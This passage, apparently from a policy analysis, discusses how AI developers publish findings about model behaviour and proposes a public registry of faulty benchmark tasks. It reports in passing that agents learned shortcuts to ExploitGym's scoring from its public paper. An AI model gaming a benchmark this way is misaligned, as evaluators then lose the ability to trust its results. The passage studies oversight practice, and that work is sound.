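Publishing a finding lets other developers search their own logs, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure in July. Anthropic is now setting up a regular process for reporting findings about its models' behavior that aren't in system cards, with criteria for what it reports and when. It has also released the full Mythos 5 transcript, which lets outsiders check its interpretation of the most serious incident. The transcript is more useful than a summary, particularly since Anthropic's first interpretation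 was wrong.

Regular publication should reduce the temptation to disclose only when an outsider is about to. But Anthropic sets the criteria, and it can report only what its own reviews find. Readers will need to know which logs the company searched and what it searched for, since a month with few findings could mean either good behavior or little searching.

A proposed public registry of benchmark problems would cover faults in the tests themselves. Evaluators could list impossible tasks, wrong answer keys and known shortcuts so that the next team doesn't have to find them again. For example, ExploitGym's creators said that some of its tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI looked into that claim in its investigation after the attack. A registry entry might have prompted someone to remove those tasks, or at least to watch the agents working on them.

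A registry would help only evaluators who consult it before a run. An agent with internet access could also learn a shortcut from a detailed entry, much as agents learned about ExploitGym's scoring from its public paper, so some details might have to stay private until someone fixes the test. The registry would also list only faults in benchmarks, so it would not cover models that misbehave on sound benchmarks.
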